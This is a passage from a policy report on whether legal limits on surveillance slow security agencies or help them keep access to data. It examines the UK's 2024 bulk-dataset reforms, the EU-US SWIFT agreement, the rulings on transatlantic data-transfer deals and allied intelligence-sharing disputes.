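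But Anderson also wrote that the transparency and oversight in the 2016 act had helped win public and parliamentary support for the agencies' powers and secure the mutual recognition behind a data access agreement with the United States. The act may therefore have put off some partners and reassured others, and the review did not compare the two effects.

His evidence on lost opportunities is better than most because he checked many of the agencies' examples with the teams involved. He found MI6's examples the most striking, and learned of occasions when an opportunity passed while a fairly harmless dataset awaited authorisation. But he could not publish the details or say how often this happened, and the agencies chose which cases to show him. In a fast-moving investigation, a dataset might lose half its value in three months, which is about the median wait for an MI5 warrant. A slowly changing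 list of companies would lose little value over the same period.

### What the critics said, and the lighter regime of 2024

The civil-liberties groups Liberty and Privacy International told Anderson that the existing safeguards were inadequate. Privacy International (2023) argued that the growth of digital data was nothing new and that Anderson's own earlier report had discussed big data and machine learning at length before Parliament passed the 2016 act. Anderson accepted that most of the trends were predictable but answered that they had continued at speed. The critics were partly right, since Parliament could have foreseen that agencies would want to train models. It was harder to foresee that the standard training sets would become too large for anyone to check.

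The agencies had asked to decide for themselves which datasets carried "low or no" expectation of privacy and to approve those internally. Anderson supported a lighter category but insisted that a judge approve what went into it, because the agencies would always have an interest in putting data there. He also reported that the change would be limited, with MI5 and MI6 estimating that about 20% of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ about 8%.

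He also noted that no minister or judge had ever refused to renew a dataset warrant. A critic could conclude that the approval is a formality, and an advocate of speed could conclude that the checks cause delay without preventing anything. The agencies may also have prepared their cases carefully because they knew a judge would read them. The refusal rate is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

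Parliament adopted most of his plan in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, whose main provisions took effect that October. The new Part 7A covers datasets in which people could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Once a Judicial Commissioner approves a category of such datasets, an agency can add new ones to it without separate approval. Other dataset warrants now last twelve months instead of six. The act also added a safeguard in Part 7B, which requires an agency to get a warrant to examine bulk datasets that somebody else holds. The 2016 act did not cover such datasets.

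In its reply to a government consultation on the detailed codes, Privacy International objected that the drafts left too much room for arbitrary decisions and risked breaching the right to privacy. IPCO, which oversees the agencies' use of these powers, recorded in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) that the judges also had concerns about how the agencies had defined their first draft categories.

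The office also disputed how the government's draft code treated machine learning. The draft suggested that using data to build and test models could be a factor when an agency judges the expectation of privacy. IPCO agreed that the use is relevant but warned that, depending on the model's purpose, it might point towards a higher expectation of privacy. An agency that wants to train a face-matching tool on public photographs can't assume that the lighter regime applies just because the pictures are online.

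IPCO's report for 2024 covers only the first eleven weeks of Part 7A, and its table of warrants lists no approvals under that part. Under the older rules, the judges considered 159 dataset warrants that year and refused one. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, argued that the act leaves serious gaps now that agencies probably use AI to summarise, translate and profile. The group's objection has shifted from data collection to data use. Anderson made a related point in 2023, when he wrote that the law might need to focus less on how agencies obtain bulk data and more on how they analyse it.

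### What the reforms moved, and what nobody has timed

| | Dutch temporary act | British amendment act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Investigations of states with offensive cyber programmes | Datasets with little or no expectation of privacy |
| Moved | Control of some steps, from before the operation to during and after it | Judicial approval, from the single dataset to the category |
| Removed | The targeting requirement when sampling cables | The full advance search for sensitive data |
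| Added | Binding powers for the CTIVD, appeals to a court | Warrants for datasets that others hold |
| Speed gain | Not measured; some reviews took longer | Not measured in the 2024 report |

The Dutch reform changed when the check happens, while the British reform mainly changed how much data one check covers. The British approach is likely to save more time in training AI models, because a developer can swap datasets within an approved category. The Dutch approach is better suited to following a hacker between servers, because speed matters most once the operation is under way.

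Checks during an operation need overseers with enough staff to carry them out. If a government moves control to this later stage and then underfunds it, it has in effect removed that control. The TIB hired three advisers in 2025, partly because the new appeals took so much time. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4% as demand for its work rose, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

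Neither reform came with a way to measure its effect. MI5 already has a figure for its median warrant time, and publishing the same figure for Part 7A would show how much time the new regime saves. The Dutch services could record how long they take to follow a target to a new server, before and after the change. Without such figures, the case for both reforms rests on the earlier delays.

Keeping more data also creates a security risk, which the argument about speed tends to leave out. In May 2026 members of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), asked ministers how safely the services store bulk data. They cited an employee of the national counterterrorism coordinator whom the authorities suspected of passing state secrets to a foreign intelligence service. In October, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ had lost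 track of memory sticks, hard drives and other media, some of which may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO did not allege that any had reached an adversary, and GCHQ presented the matter as poor record-keeping. Both cases show why storage rules can protect a service as well as the public.

### Other causes of delay in defence AI

Dutch and British intelligence services mostly handle data about people, while much military AI works on sensor readings, maintenance records or images of equipment. Audits of the US Department of Defense give some idea of what slows AI in the department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on AI for weapon systems in February 2022, on buying AI in June 2023 and on the AI workforce in December 2023. All three reports are older than the department's 2026 strategy.

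- **Data quality.** In 2022 the GAO named a lack of usable data for training models as a problem specific to AI. The armed forces may own a great deal of data and still lack labelled examples in a consistent format.
- **Procurement.** The same report described long acquisition processes, a problem the department has with software in general. In 2023 the GAO found that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.
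- **Staff.** The 2022 report also noted a shortage of skilled workers. By the end of 2023 the department had still not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could not work out how many more people it needed.
- **Security authorisation.** New software needs approval before it can run on military networks, one of the barriers that Hegseth's memorandum targets.

The GAO's reports do not list surveillance and privacy law among the main causes of delay. This is limited evidence that these laws cause little delay, because the auditors did not set out to measure the effect of civil-liberties rules and did not examine classified intelligence databases. Some data problems may also be partly legal, for instance when an office withholds records about Americans. The audits don't divide the total delay among its causes, so the share due to civil-liberties limits can't be calculated from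 them.

How much civil-liberties rules slow an agency depends on how it uses AI. They cause almost no delay for software that predicts when an aircraft needs repair. But a three-month wait for a warrant is a serious obstacle for an agency that trains models on text from the open web, and it is three times as long as the 30 days in which Hegseth wants vendors to be able to deploy a new model.

Ordinary project failures can cause even longer delays, including in work that exists only because of surveillance law. British police forces and other law enforcement agencies manage their interception warrants on an ageing Home Office computer system. The Home Office planned to replace it in 2020, then moved the date to 2025/26. In July 2024 it gave up on a central replacement and told the agencies to develop their own.

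## European data for American security services: bank transfers and court rulings

American security services also use data held in Europe or sent from there, and European institutions can refuse access to it or attach conditions. The European Parliament did so in 2010 with records of bank transfers, which the US Treasury searches for signs of terrorist financing. The EU's highest court did so in 2015 and 2020 with commercial data that European companies send to American firms. US intelligence agencies can then demand that data from the firms. Security AI analyzes similar data, including payment records and messages, though neither dispute was about AI.

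### Secret access to bank transfers

SWIFT, a Belgian company that banks own jointly, runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending SWIFT binding orders for these messages under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP). SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages on servers in Europe and the United States, so an American order could cover messages about a transfer between two European banks.

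The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Belgium's privacy regulator concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, and in 2007 the Treasury promised the EU that it would use the data only against terrorism. The orders continued, and SWIFT kept obeying them.

The Treasury's access shrank because SWIFT reorganised its servers, partly to ease the privacy dispute and partly for capacity. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) explains that from 1 January 2010 one processing zone was in the United States and the other in the EU. SWIFT no longer kept a mirror copy of the European messages on American territory, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to get them.

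### The vote of February 2010

The EU's national governments approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a say in such agreements, as the Parliament's Greens/EFA group (2010) pointed out. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2010 and was to last nine months, according to DW's *No to SWIFT deal* (2010).

On 11 February the Parliament rejected the SWIFT agreement with the United States by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, after a motion to postpone the decision failed by only 15 votes. The Parliament cited privacy, proportionality and reciprocity, and said the vote made the text legally void, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*. Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, who led the Parliament's work on the agreement, told the press that the rules on transferring and storing data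 were out of proportion to the security they supposedly provided, Out-Law reported. Before the vote, Adam Szubin, the Treasury official in charge of the programme, had warned of security gaps and serious diplomatic consequences, according to Finextra's *Parliament votes to scrap EU-US Swift data transfer deal*.

Negotiators finished a revised agreement within five months. The Parliament consented on 8 July, and the agreement took effect on 1 August 2010. The gap lasted seven months from SWIFT's change of servers, or a little under six months from the vote.

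The interruption was only partial, because the Treasury could still order messages stored in the United States and still held those received in earlier years. IAPP's *Parliament rejects SWIFT data accord* (2010) cited a New York Times report that the United States could also seek the data by other means. Szubin's warning may have been right, but there seems to be no public estimate of the harm the gap caused.

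### What the second agreement added

The agreement of August 2010 lets the Treasury keep receiving European messages under these main conditions:

- **A check on each request.** The Treasury sends a copy of its request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which verifies that the request is as narrow as possible. SWIFT must then hand over the data.
- **Limits on searches.** An analyst must record a link to terrorism before searching. Overseers whom SWIFT and the European Commission appoint can watch searches as they happen and block them.
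- **Deletion.** The Treasury deletes messages that no analyst has extracted within five years of receiving them.
- **Excluded data.** The Treasury may not request payments made within the Single Euro Payments Area, Europe's system for ordinary euro transfers.
- **Leads for Europe.** European authorities can ask the Treasury to run searches for them.

The agreement also bans data mining and automated profiling of the messages. Analysts can look up a suspect's transfers, but they may not use software to search everybody's payments for suspicious patterns. Security services would most want AI for this kind of search, and banning it is part of how the agreement protects access to the data.

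### What the reviews found

European and American officials review the programme together every few years. The sixth review covered the three years to November 2021. In that time Europol checked 33 requests and took two days on average. The overseers verified all 29,807 searches within one working day, questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about 0.4%, because the search terms were too broad. The European reviewers picked 20 searches to examine in detail and found no violations.

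The reviewers did find weaknesses. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept a copy of some data beyond the five-year limit. It deleted the copy, which analysts could not search, a week later. A more lasting problem is that messages an analyst opens for a few seconds and never uses count as extracted, so the five-year limit does not apply to them. The reviewers got no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them. The agreement's route to redress also remained untested, because nobody had filed a claim since 2010.

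Europol's check on the Treasury's requests may be weaker than it looks. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's data protection complained that the requests were too vague to verify. The paperwork has since improved, but Europol also benefits from the programme, because it receives nearly half of all the leads. In 2022 the European Commission reminded both sides that Europol's work with the Treasury on terrorist threats must stay separate from its role in checking requests.

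European demand for searches has grown in most periods since the agreement began.

| Period | Requests from Europe | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 to January 2011 | 15 | 2.5 |
| February 2011 to September 2012 | 94 | 4.7 |
| October 2012 to February 2014 | 70 | 4.1 |
| March 2014 to December 2015 | 192 | 8.7 |
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 402 | 11.5 |
| December 2018 to November 2021 | 508 | 14.1 |

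In the last of these periods, the programme produced more than 58,000 leads for Europe, a figure that Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* highlighted. The number is hard to interpret because one answer can contain hundreds of leads, 202 requests produced none, and the Treasury complained that European authorities often didn't say whether the leads had been useful. The reviewers relied mainly on cases that the Treasury and European police had chosen, including the investigation of a terrorist attack in Vienna.

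The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the TFTP in 2020 and concluded that it was of significant value against terrorism and protected privacy appropriately. The board had been much more critical of the telephone records programme six years earlier, which makes its approval of the TFTP somewhat more credible.

### A short delay, then long access

The programme is still running. In its 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, the European Commission described the agreement as a source of valuable leads. By August 2026, a gap of about seven months had led to sixteen years of access. This is the clearest example so far of a limit that caused little delay and came with lasting access to data.

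In the trade-off model, at a discount rate of 0.05, a seven-month delay and the loss of 0.4% of searches reduce the capability's value by about 3%. The safeguards would then be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly chance of losing access from 5.3% to 5%. At a discount rate of 0.5, the loss rises to about a quarter of the value, and the safeguards would have to lower the yearly chance from 24% to 5%. These rough estimates exclude what the Treasury loses through the ban on profiling, which could be a large share of the value now that AI has improved.

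It is less clear that the safeguards made the access last. The Treasury had already used SWIFT's data for eight years without an agreement, three of them after newspapers exposed the programme. The agreement the Parliament rejected would have expired after nine months, so the two sides would soon have had to negotiate a longer one anyway. The Parliament's refusal delayed access and improved the terms, but nobody knows whether a long-term agreement with weaker safeguards would have collapsed.

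Self-interest also helped to preserve the agreement, because it gave European police leads they could not easily obtain elsewhere. In October 2013, after press reports that the NSA had tapped SWIFT's network, the European Parliament no longer trusted the safeguards and called for a suspension. The Commission consulted the US government, accepted its assurances and kept the agreement.

The European Commission plans to have an EU-wide system for tracking terrorist and criminal money by 2030. It would cover crypto-assets and the euro transfers that the agreement excludes. If it works, European police will depend less on the Treasury's searches, and the Parliament could make tougher demands with less risk to their investigations.

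The European Parliament's consent was legally required in 2010, so the safeguards were partly a condition of getting any access to the European messages. Anyone who argues that the safeguards slowed the Treasury down has to explain how it could have got the data faster without them. It could perhaps have pressed SWIFT's American office for data held in Europe, but SWIFT would then have had to break either American or European law.

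### The surveillance rules that the European court rejected

European companies routinely send personal data to the United States, for instance when they store customer records with an American cloud provider. EU law generally forbids this unless the receiving country protects the data about as well as the EU does. The European Commission can decide that a country meets this standard, which lets companies send data there freely. The Commission has done so under three successive agreements for companies in the United States that sign up to a set of privacy rules.

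| Agreement | In force | How it ended | Time until the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 to October 2015 | Court of Justice annulled it | nine months |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Court of Justice annulled it | three years |
| Data Privacy Framework | since July 2023 | still in force | |

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, brought the cases that ended Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. He filed his first complaint, about Facebook, after the Snowden disclosures. In both cases the European Court of Justice found that US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

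In 2015 the judges objected that American national security demands overrode the privacy promises companies made under Safe Harbor, and that nothing in the agreement limited those demands or let Europeans contest them. They did not closely examine individual US surveillance laws until 2020, when they found two sets of rules inadequate. They found that Section 702, under which no court approves individual targets, did not sufficiently limit the power to target foreigners. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs surveillance outside that statute, let the NSA tap undersea cables with no judge involved. Neither set of rules gave Europeans rights they could enforce in court. Privacy Shield had created an ombudsperson in the State Department for their complaints, but that official could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

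### The 2022 order and its redress court

President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It listed the purposes for which agencies may intercept communications and prohibited others, such as suppressing dissent. It also required agencies to consider foreigners' privacy and to limit collection to what was necessary and proportionate to an intelligence priority. The order led to a Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints and can bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission then approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

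The order seems to have slowed the agencies very little. Uren (2026), in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, recalled judging at the time that it would not materially change American collection. He also noted that the intelligence agencies recorded a single European complaint in 2024. A complainant is unlikely to receive a substantive answer, because the evidence is secret. A defender of limits could argue that the order protected a valuable flow of data while barely hindering the agencies. Critics could fairly reply that it barely hindered them because it limited so little.

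The redress court's independence is also in doubt. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), a statement by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, describes the court as an executive body inside the Justice Department. Its independence rests on the executive order, which a president can change at any time.

### An oversight board without a quorum

The framework also depends on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to check every year that the redress court works properly. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democratic members asking them to resign within two days. They refused, and the president dismissed them. This left the board with one Republican member and no quorum.

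Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that the president had fired them illegally and ordered their reinstatement, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that in October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case. The litigation continued in November 2026.

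The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board approved a review of Section 702 in December 2024, while it still had a quorum, and its staff finished the review in April 2026. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue a finding like the one it made in 2020 on the SWIFT programme, which the European reviewers cited as part of the evidence of American oversight.

Soon after the dismissals, Fortune (2025) warned that the transatlantic arrangement would lose a central support if the board were paralysed. Twenty-two months later, the Data Privacy Framework was still in force, which weakens the prediction that a country quickly loses access to data after losing safeguards. However, Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years before the court annulled it, and the court has not yet ruled on the framework as it now stands.

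### The challenges since 2025

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, arguing that the redress court was not independent and that the agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected all his claims on 3 September 2025. It judged the framework on conditions when the Commission approved it in 2023, before the president dismissed the board's members. The ruling also confirmed that the Commission can keep reviewing the framework as American law changes, according to BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* (2025). *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

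Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (Official Journal of the EU, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The court had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The ruling created another problem for the framework because the FTC enforces the promises that companies make under it, and EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and asked the Commission to withdraw it. The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious. In the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*,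 sent on their behalf on 31 July, Talus (2026) asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they saw no threat to the framework. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial part of the framework, not access by governments. Propp and Swire argue in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (2026) that the redress court survives the ruling. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Skadden says that the Commission is unlikely to repeal the framework but warns that the Court of Justice could still annul it. Schrems's lawyers are preparing another case.

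### Why the data kept flowing

Data transfers continued after the court struck down an agreement. Most companies switched to standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved contract terms in which the American recipient promises to protect the data. In 2020 the court upheld these clauses but told companies to check whether the receiving country's law lets the recipient keep its promise.

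Replacements therefore came quickly, and American intelligence suffered no visible loss. The number of people targeted worldwide under Section 702 rose from about 203,000 in 2020 to about 350,000 in 2025. The agencies do not publish how many of the targets used European services, so that number could have fallen, but no official seems to have reported a drop.

The contracts were an imperfect replacement. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transferring data under standard clauses and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The Data Privacy Framework came into force two months later, before the order took effect. If negotiators had taken another year, the order might have cut off a large source of messages.

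The data also differs from what allied services give one another. European companies send it for commercial reasons, and the American agencies then collect some of it by compelling companies to cooperate. No European government has to trust the NSA for this to work. When a court objects, the companies pay for lawyers, new contracts and fines, while the agencies go on as before. The agencies have little reason to accept limits to protect the transfers, and the pressure on Washington came largely from trade. More than 3,700 organisations took part in the framework in November 2026.

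The rulings are therefore poor evidence that legitimacy brings cooperation. They fit the legal argument for durability better. Courts struck down two agreements because surveillance rules gave foreigners no enforceable rights, while the agreement with stronger limits has survived its first challenge. But a limit reassures a foreign court only if the court expects it to last, and it may not expect that of limits that rest on an executive order and on a board whose members a president can dismiss.

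If the Court of Justice annuls the framework because of American surveillance, companies may also be unable to rely on the standard contracts. Klingvall said that *Slaughter* does not affect these contracts. noyb argues that it usually does, because companies' assessments of American law rely on the oversight board and the redress court. If the judges agreed with noyb and regulators enforced the ruling, companies might have to keep European data in Europe, as SWIFT did in 2010, and the US government might again need Europe's consent to obtain the data.

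## Intelligence sharing among allies: when legal limits stopped it and when they kept it going

American agencies can compel companies to hand over European data, but allied intelligence services share by choice. A service that loses confidence in a partner can therefore share less. If limits on a state's conduct help it keep partners, the effect should show up in intelligence sharing. The cases involve intercepted messages, prisoners and drug boats, but hardly any AI.

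### Markings, promises and barter

The closest group of sharing partners is the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It grew out of a signals intelligence agreement that the United States and Britain signed in 1946 and published in 2010. Under the agreement, the parties share by default and must ask for an exception to withhold something. Sharing with other European services is usually narrower and depends on the subject. According to Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence*, the United States gets better access to particular regions and communities through these relationships, in exchange for its reach and technology.

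Originator control is the rule that a service may not pass on or reuse shared intelligence without the consent of the service that supplied it. Markings on each document put the rule into practice. "REL TO", followed by a list of countries, shows which partners may see a report, and "NOFORN" keeps it from all foreigners. An American analyst who wants to give a British report to a third country, or a prosecutor who wants to use it in court, needs British consent first. No court enforces the rule between states. Services obey it because they want partners to protect their material in return.

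A supplier can also set conditions on how a partner uses its intelligence. It may share a suspect's location only if the partner promises not to mistreat him or not to use it for an air strike. After sharing the information, though, the supplier can rarely check whether the partner keeps that promise.

Canada's federal police gave American agencies inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without the usual restrictions on its use. In 2002 American officials detained him in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A public inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on the Canadian information, and the Canadian government paid him C$10.5 million.

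An intelligence service that distrusts a partner seldom ends the relationship. Just Security compares sharing to a network of pipes and valves. A service can close one valve by applying a stricter handling marking, leaving out a subject or requiring a lawyer's approval. Neither side has much reason to announce these restrictions, so the public cases are probably a small share of the total.

### A British court publishes American material

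Pakistani officers arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, in Karachi in April 2002. He said that interrogators tortured him in Morocco before he was taken to Guantánamo Bay. In 2008, facing a US military trial, he asked the High Court in London to order the British government to give his lawyers documents that might show how interrogators had obtained his confessions. The court ruled in his favour, and the judges also wanted to publish seven paragraphs of their judgment that summarised what the Americans had told British intelligence services about his treatment.

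The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, objected because the information came from American reports, and publishing it without consent would break originator control. American officials warned London that disclosure could harm existing intelligence-sharing arrangements. In February 2009 the judges reluctantly kept the paragraphs secret because of that warning. In October they changed their minds, partly because the Obama administration had published memos about CIA interrogation methods.

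In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication of the paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed's treatment. By then a US federal judge, ruling in another prisoner's case, had accepted Mohamed's account of his torture, and much of the information was therefore already public. According to the paragraphs, interrogators had deprived Mohamed of sleep, shackled him during interviews and played on his fear of disappearing.

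The White House said it was deeply disappointed by the ruling. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, said that the decision created "additional challenges" but that the United States and Britain would remain united against extremists. In 2012 Kenneth Clarke, the British justice secretary, said he was sure the Americans had started to disclose less. There seems to be no public account of specific intelligence they withheld.

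The British government then changed the law to reassure its partners. In November 2010 it had settled damages claims from 16 current and former Guantánamo prisoners, including Mohamed, partly to avoid a fight over secret evidence. The next year the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold closed hearings in ordinary civil cases unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament allowed them in the Justice and Security Act 2013. In a closed hearing the judge sees the secret evidence while the claimant and his lawyers stay outside. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, represents the claimant's interests but normally cannot discuss the evidence with him. The act also bars courts from ordering the kind of disclosure Mohamed had won when the material is sensitive intelligence. Many special advocates opposed closed hearings as unfair.

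The case partly counts against the durability argument. The courts' power to publish evidence of abuse put a partnership at risk, and Parliament reduced the risk by weakening that power. In the trade-off model, the constraint may have raised the chance of losing access. But the paragraphs were embarrassing only because interrogators had mistreated a prisoner. If a rule had prevented the mistreatment, the court would have had no evidence of abuse to publish, and the partnership would have been safer.

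The judges in the Mohamed case had revealed what an ally had said, but in a later case GCHQ had to reveal only its rules, which helped its exchange with the NSA continue. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against British intelligence agencies, ruled that GCHQ's use of messages intercepted by the NSA had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public could not know what safeguards applied. The tribunal held that the arrangement had become lawful because the agencies disclosed a summary of their rules during the case in 2014. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the British rules for receiving foreign intelligence, although it condemned parts of Britain's own bulk interception.

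### Canada stops sharing some metadata

In late 2013 the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, discovered that its systems were not properly masking details about Canadians in some of the metadata it gave to its Five Eyes partners. Canadian law forbids the CSE from directing its foreign intelligence work at Canadians and requires it to protect their privacy when it picks up their data by accident. The agency told the defence minister and the independent commissioner who reviewed its work, and in 2014 it stopped sharing the affected types of metadata.

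The public learned of this in January 2016, when the government released the annual report of the commissioner, Jean-Pierre Plouffe. He concluded that the CSE had failed to exercise due diligence and had broken the law. The defence minister, Harjit Sajjan, said that the privacy impact was low because the metadata contained no names and could not identify anybody by itself. He also said that sharing, by then suspended for about two years, would resume only when he was satisfied that effective protections were in place.

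The CSE had to fix the way its systems masked Canadians' details, and Plouffe asked Parliament for clearer rules on metadata. A new act, in force since 2019, created an Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve the minister's authorisations for foreign intelligence collection before they take effect.

Allied analysts went without some Canadian metadata for at least two years, which is a measurable delay, but nobody has published what they missed. The rest of the exchange continued, and Canada remained in the Five Eyes. The CSE's failure to notice a fault in its own software caused the delay as much as the privacy rule did. If the agency had regularly checked the masked data, it would probably have found the fault sooner and could have repaired it with a shorter interruption.

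### Germany's court rewrites the terms

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched communications for the NSA at its listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The NSA supplied search terms such as email addresses and phone numbers, and the BND returned the results. After the Snowden disclosures, a parliamentary inquiry learned that some of the terms belonged to European officials and companies. The BND stopped running the NSA's internet searches in May 2015 and, according to press reports, resumed them about eight months later, after the Americans had agreed to justify each target. Both sides also accepted closer auditing and documentation, according to Just Security.

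Germany's parliament gave bulk foreign surveillance a legal basis in 2016. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the law, and on 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found it unconstitutional. The court held that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad whose communications a German agency intercepts. It accepted that bulk foreign surveillance could be lawful, but required narrower purposes, better protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent oversight similar to a court's.

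The judgment set detailed conditions for sharing:

- **Checking the partner.** Before it passes on personal data, the BND must satisfy itself that the recipient will respect human rights and protect the data adequately.
- **Checking the search terms.** The BND may not simply run whatever terms a partner supplies. It has to check the terms and filter the results before it sends them.
- **Limits on bulk transfers.** The BND may give a partner large amounts of unsorted traffic data only for a specific and serious need.
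- **Access for overseers.** The government must arrange its agreements so that originator control does not prevent German overseers from examining shared operations.

The last condition deals with a weakness in originator control. If an overseer counts as a third party, a service can refuse to show it anything that came from abroad, and the more a service relies on partners, the less anyone can review. The court left originator control in place but asked the government to persuade partners that an overseer who keeps secrets should not count as a third party.

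The judges let the old law stand until the end of 2021 so that cooperation would not stop suddenly. Parliament passed a new law in spring 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. A new Independent Control Council, whose judicial members come from Germany's highest courts, has to approve bulk surveillance operations in advance. Partners have to commit in writing to how they will use the data and to deleting it on request.

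There seems to be no public sign that any ally left or reduced its cooperation because of the ruling, although an ally would have little reason to say so. Of the three earlier episodes, this one fits the durability argument best, because the strict limit came with a 19-month transition period and cooperation gained a legal footing that the court was less likely to strike down. But the evidence does not show that partners shared more because of the limit.

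### The Dutch services decide case by case

In the German and Canadian cases, each country applied its own privacy rules to its own agency. In 2025, several US partners began to limit what they shared because of how the US government might use it.

Dutch law is suited to such a decision. The 2017 act, whose approval rules slowed the services' own operations, also requires the civilian service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD) to assess every foreign service they work with. The AIVD (2026) lists the criteria: how well democratic institutions control the partner, its respect for human rights, its professionalism and reliability, its legal powers and technical abilities, and its level of data protection. The two services write the assessments together and revise them when they see a reason to.

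In April 2025 the Dutch services had not reduced their cooperation with the Americans, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). Six months later Erik Akerboom, then head of the AIVD, and Peter Reesink, head of the MIVD, told de Volkskrant that they now shared less. Reesink confirmed that his service sometimes no longer shared information with the Americans, and Akerboom said that his service decided case by case. Akerboom said they were alert to "the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations", according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025).

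This is the best-sourced report of a reduction in sharing, because two named officials described their own services on the record, but it gives little indication of scale. Neither man said what he was holding back, and neither could rule out that raw data containing information about Dutch citizens still reached the United States. A service can withhold a sensitive report on one subject while an automated exchange continues.

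The interior minister, Rijkaart, gave a different account in a committee debate on 17 December, saying that the intelligence relationship with the United States was unchanged and that the details were secret. The Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2026), shows members of several parties pressing him on the contradiction. One of them, Kathmann, called his answer remarkable, since the services had already made their caution public. Rijkaart replied that the services weighed each exchange with every partner, and that this did not mean relations had worsened. Asked whether the Americans now shared less in return, he said the Dutch government did not know.

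Both accounts could be true if the agreements and channels stayed the same while less material passed through them. Rijkaart also had a diplomatic reason to play the change down, and the two heads may have wanted to send Washington a message.

The reasons were mixed too. Human rights are one of the legal criteria, but the fear that politicians will distort intelligence concerns the partner's reliability. Sneller, a member of parliament for the party D66, mentioned the unpredictability of American policy, and the PVV's Lammers asked why the Netherlands would want to weaken its closest alliance. No public evidence shows how much weight each reason carried.

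Closer European cooperation is weak evidence that the Netherlands was replacing the United States as an intelligence partner. Akerboom said a group of northern European services, including those of Britain, Germany, France and Poland, was exchanging more information, including raw data, because of Russia's war in Ukraine. The AIVD more than doubled its contributions to the EU's intelligence analysis centre in 2025 and said its work with European services had reached a tipping point. Much of this would probably have happened whatever the United States did. The AIVD also says it takes care to be able to work with any foreign service if the situation requires it, so a poor assessment of a service does not automatically end an exchange.

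### Strikes on boats in the Caribbean

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. Until then the US Coast Guard had stopped such boats, arrested the crews and seized the drugs. Britain, which has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, had helped find the boats for years, usually by sending information to a joint task force in Florida.

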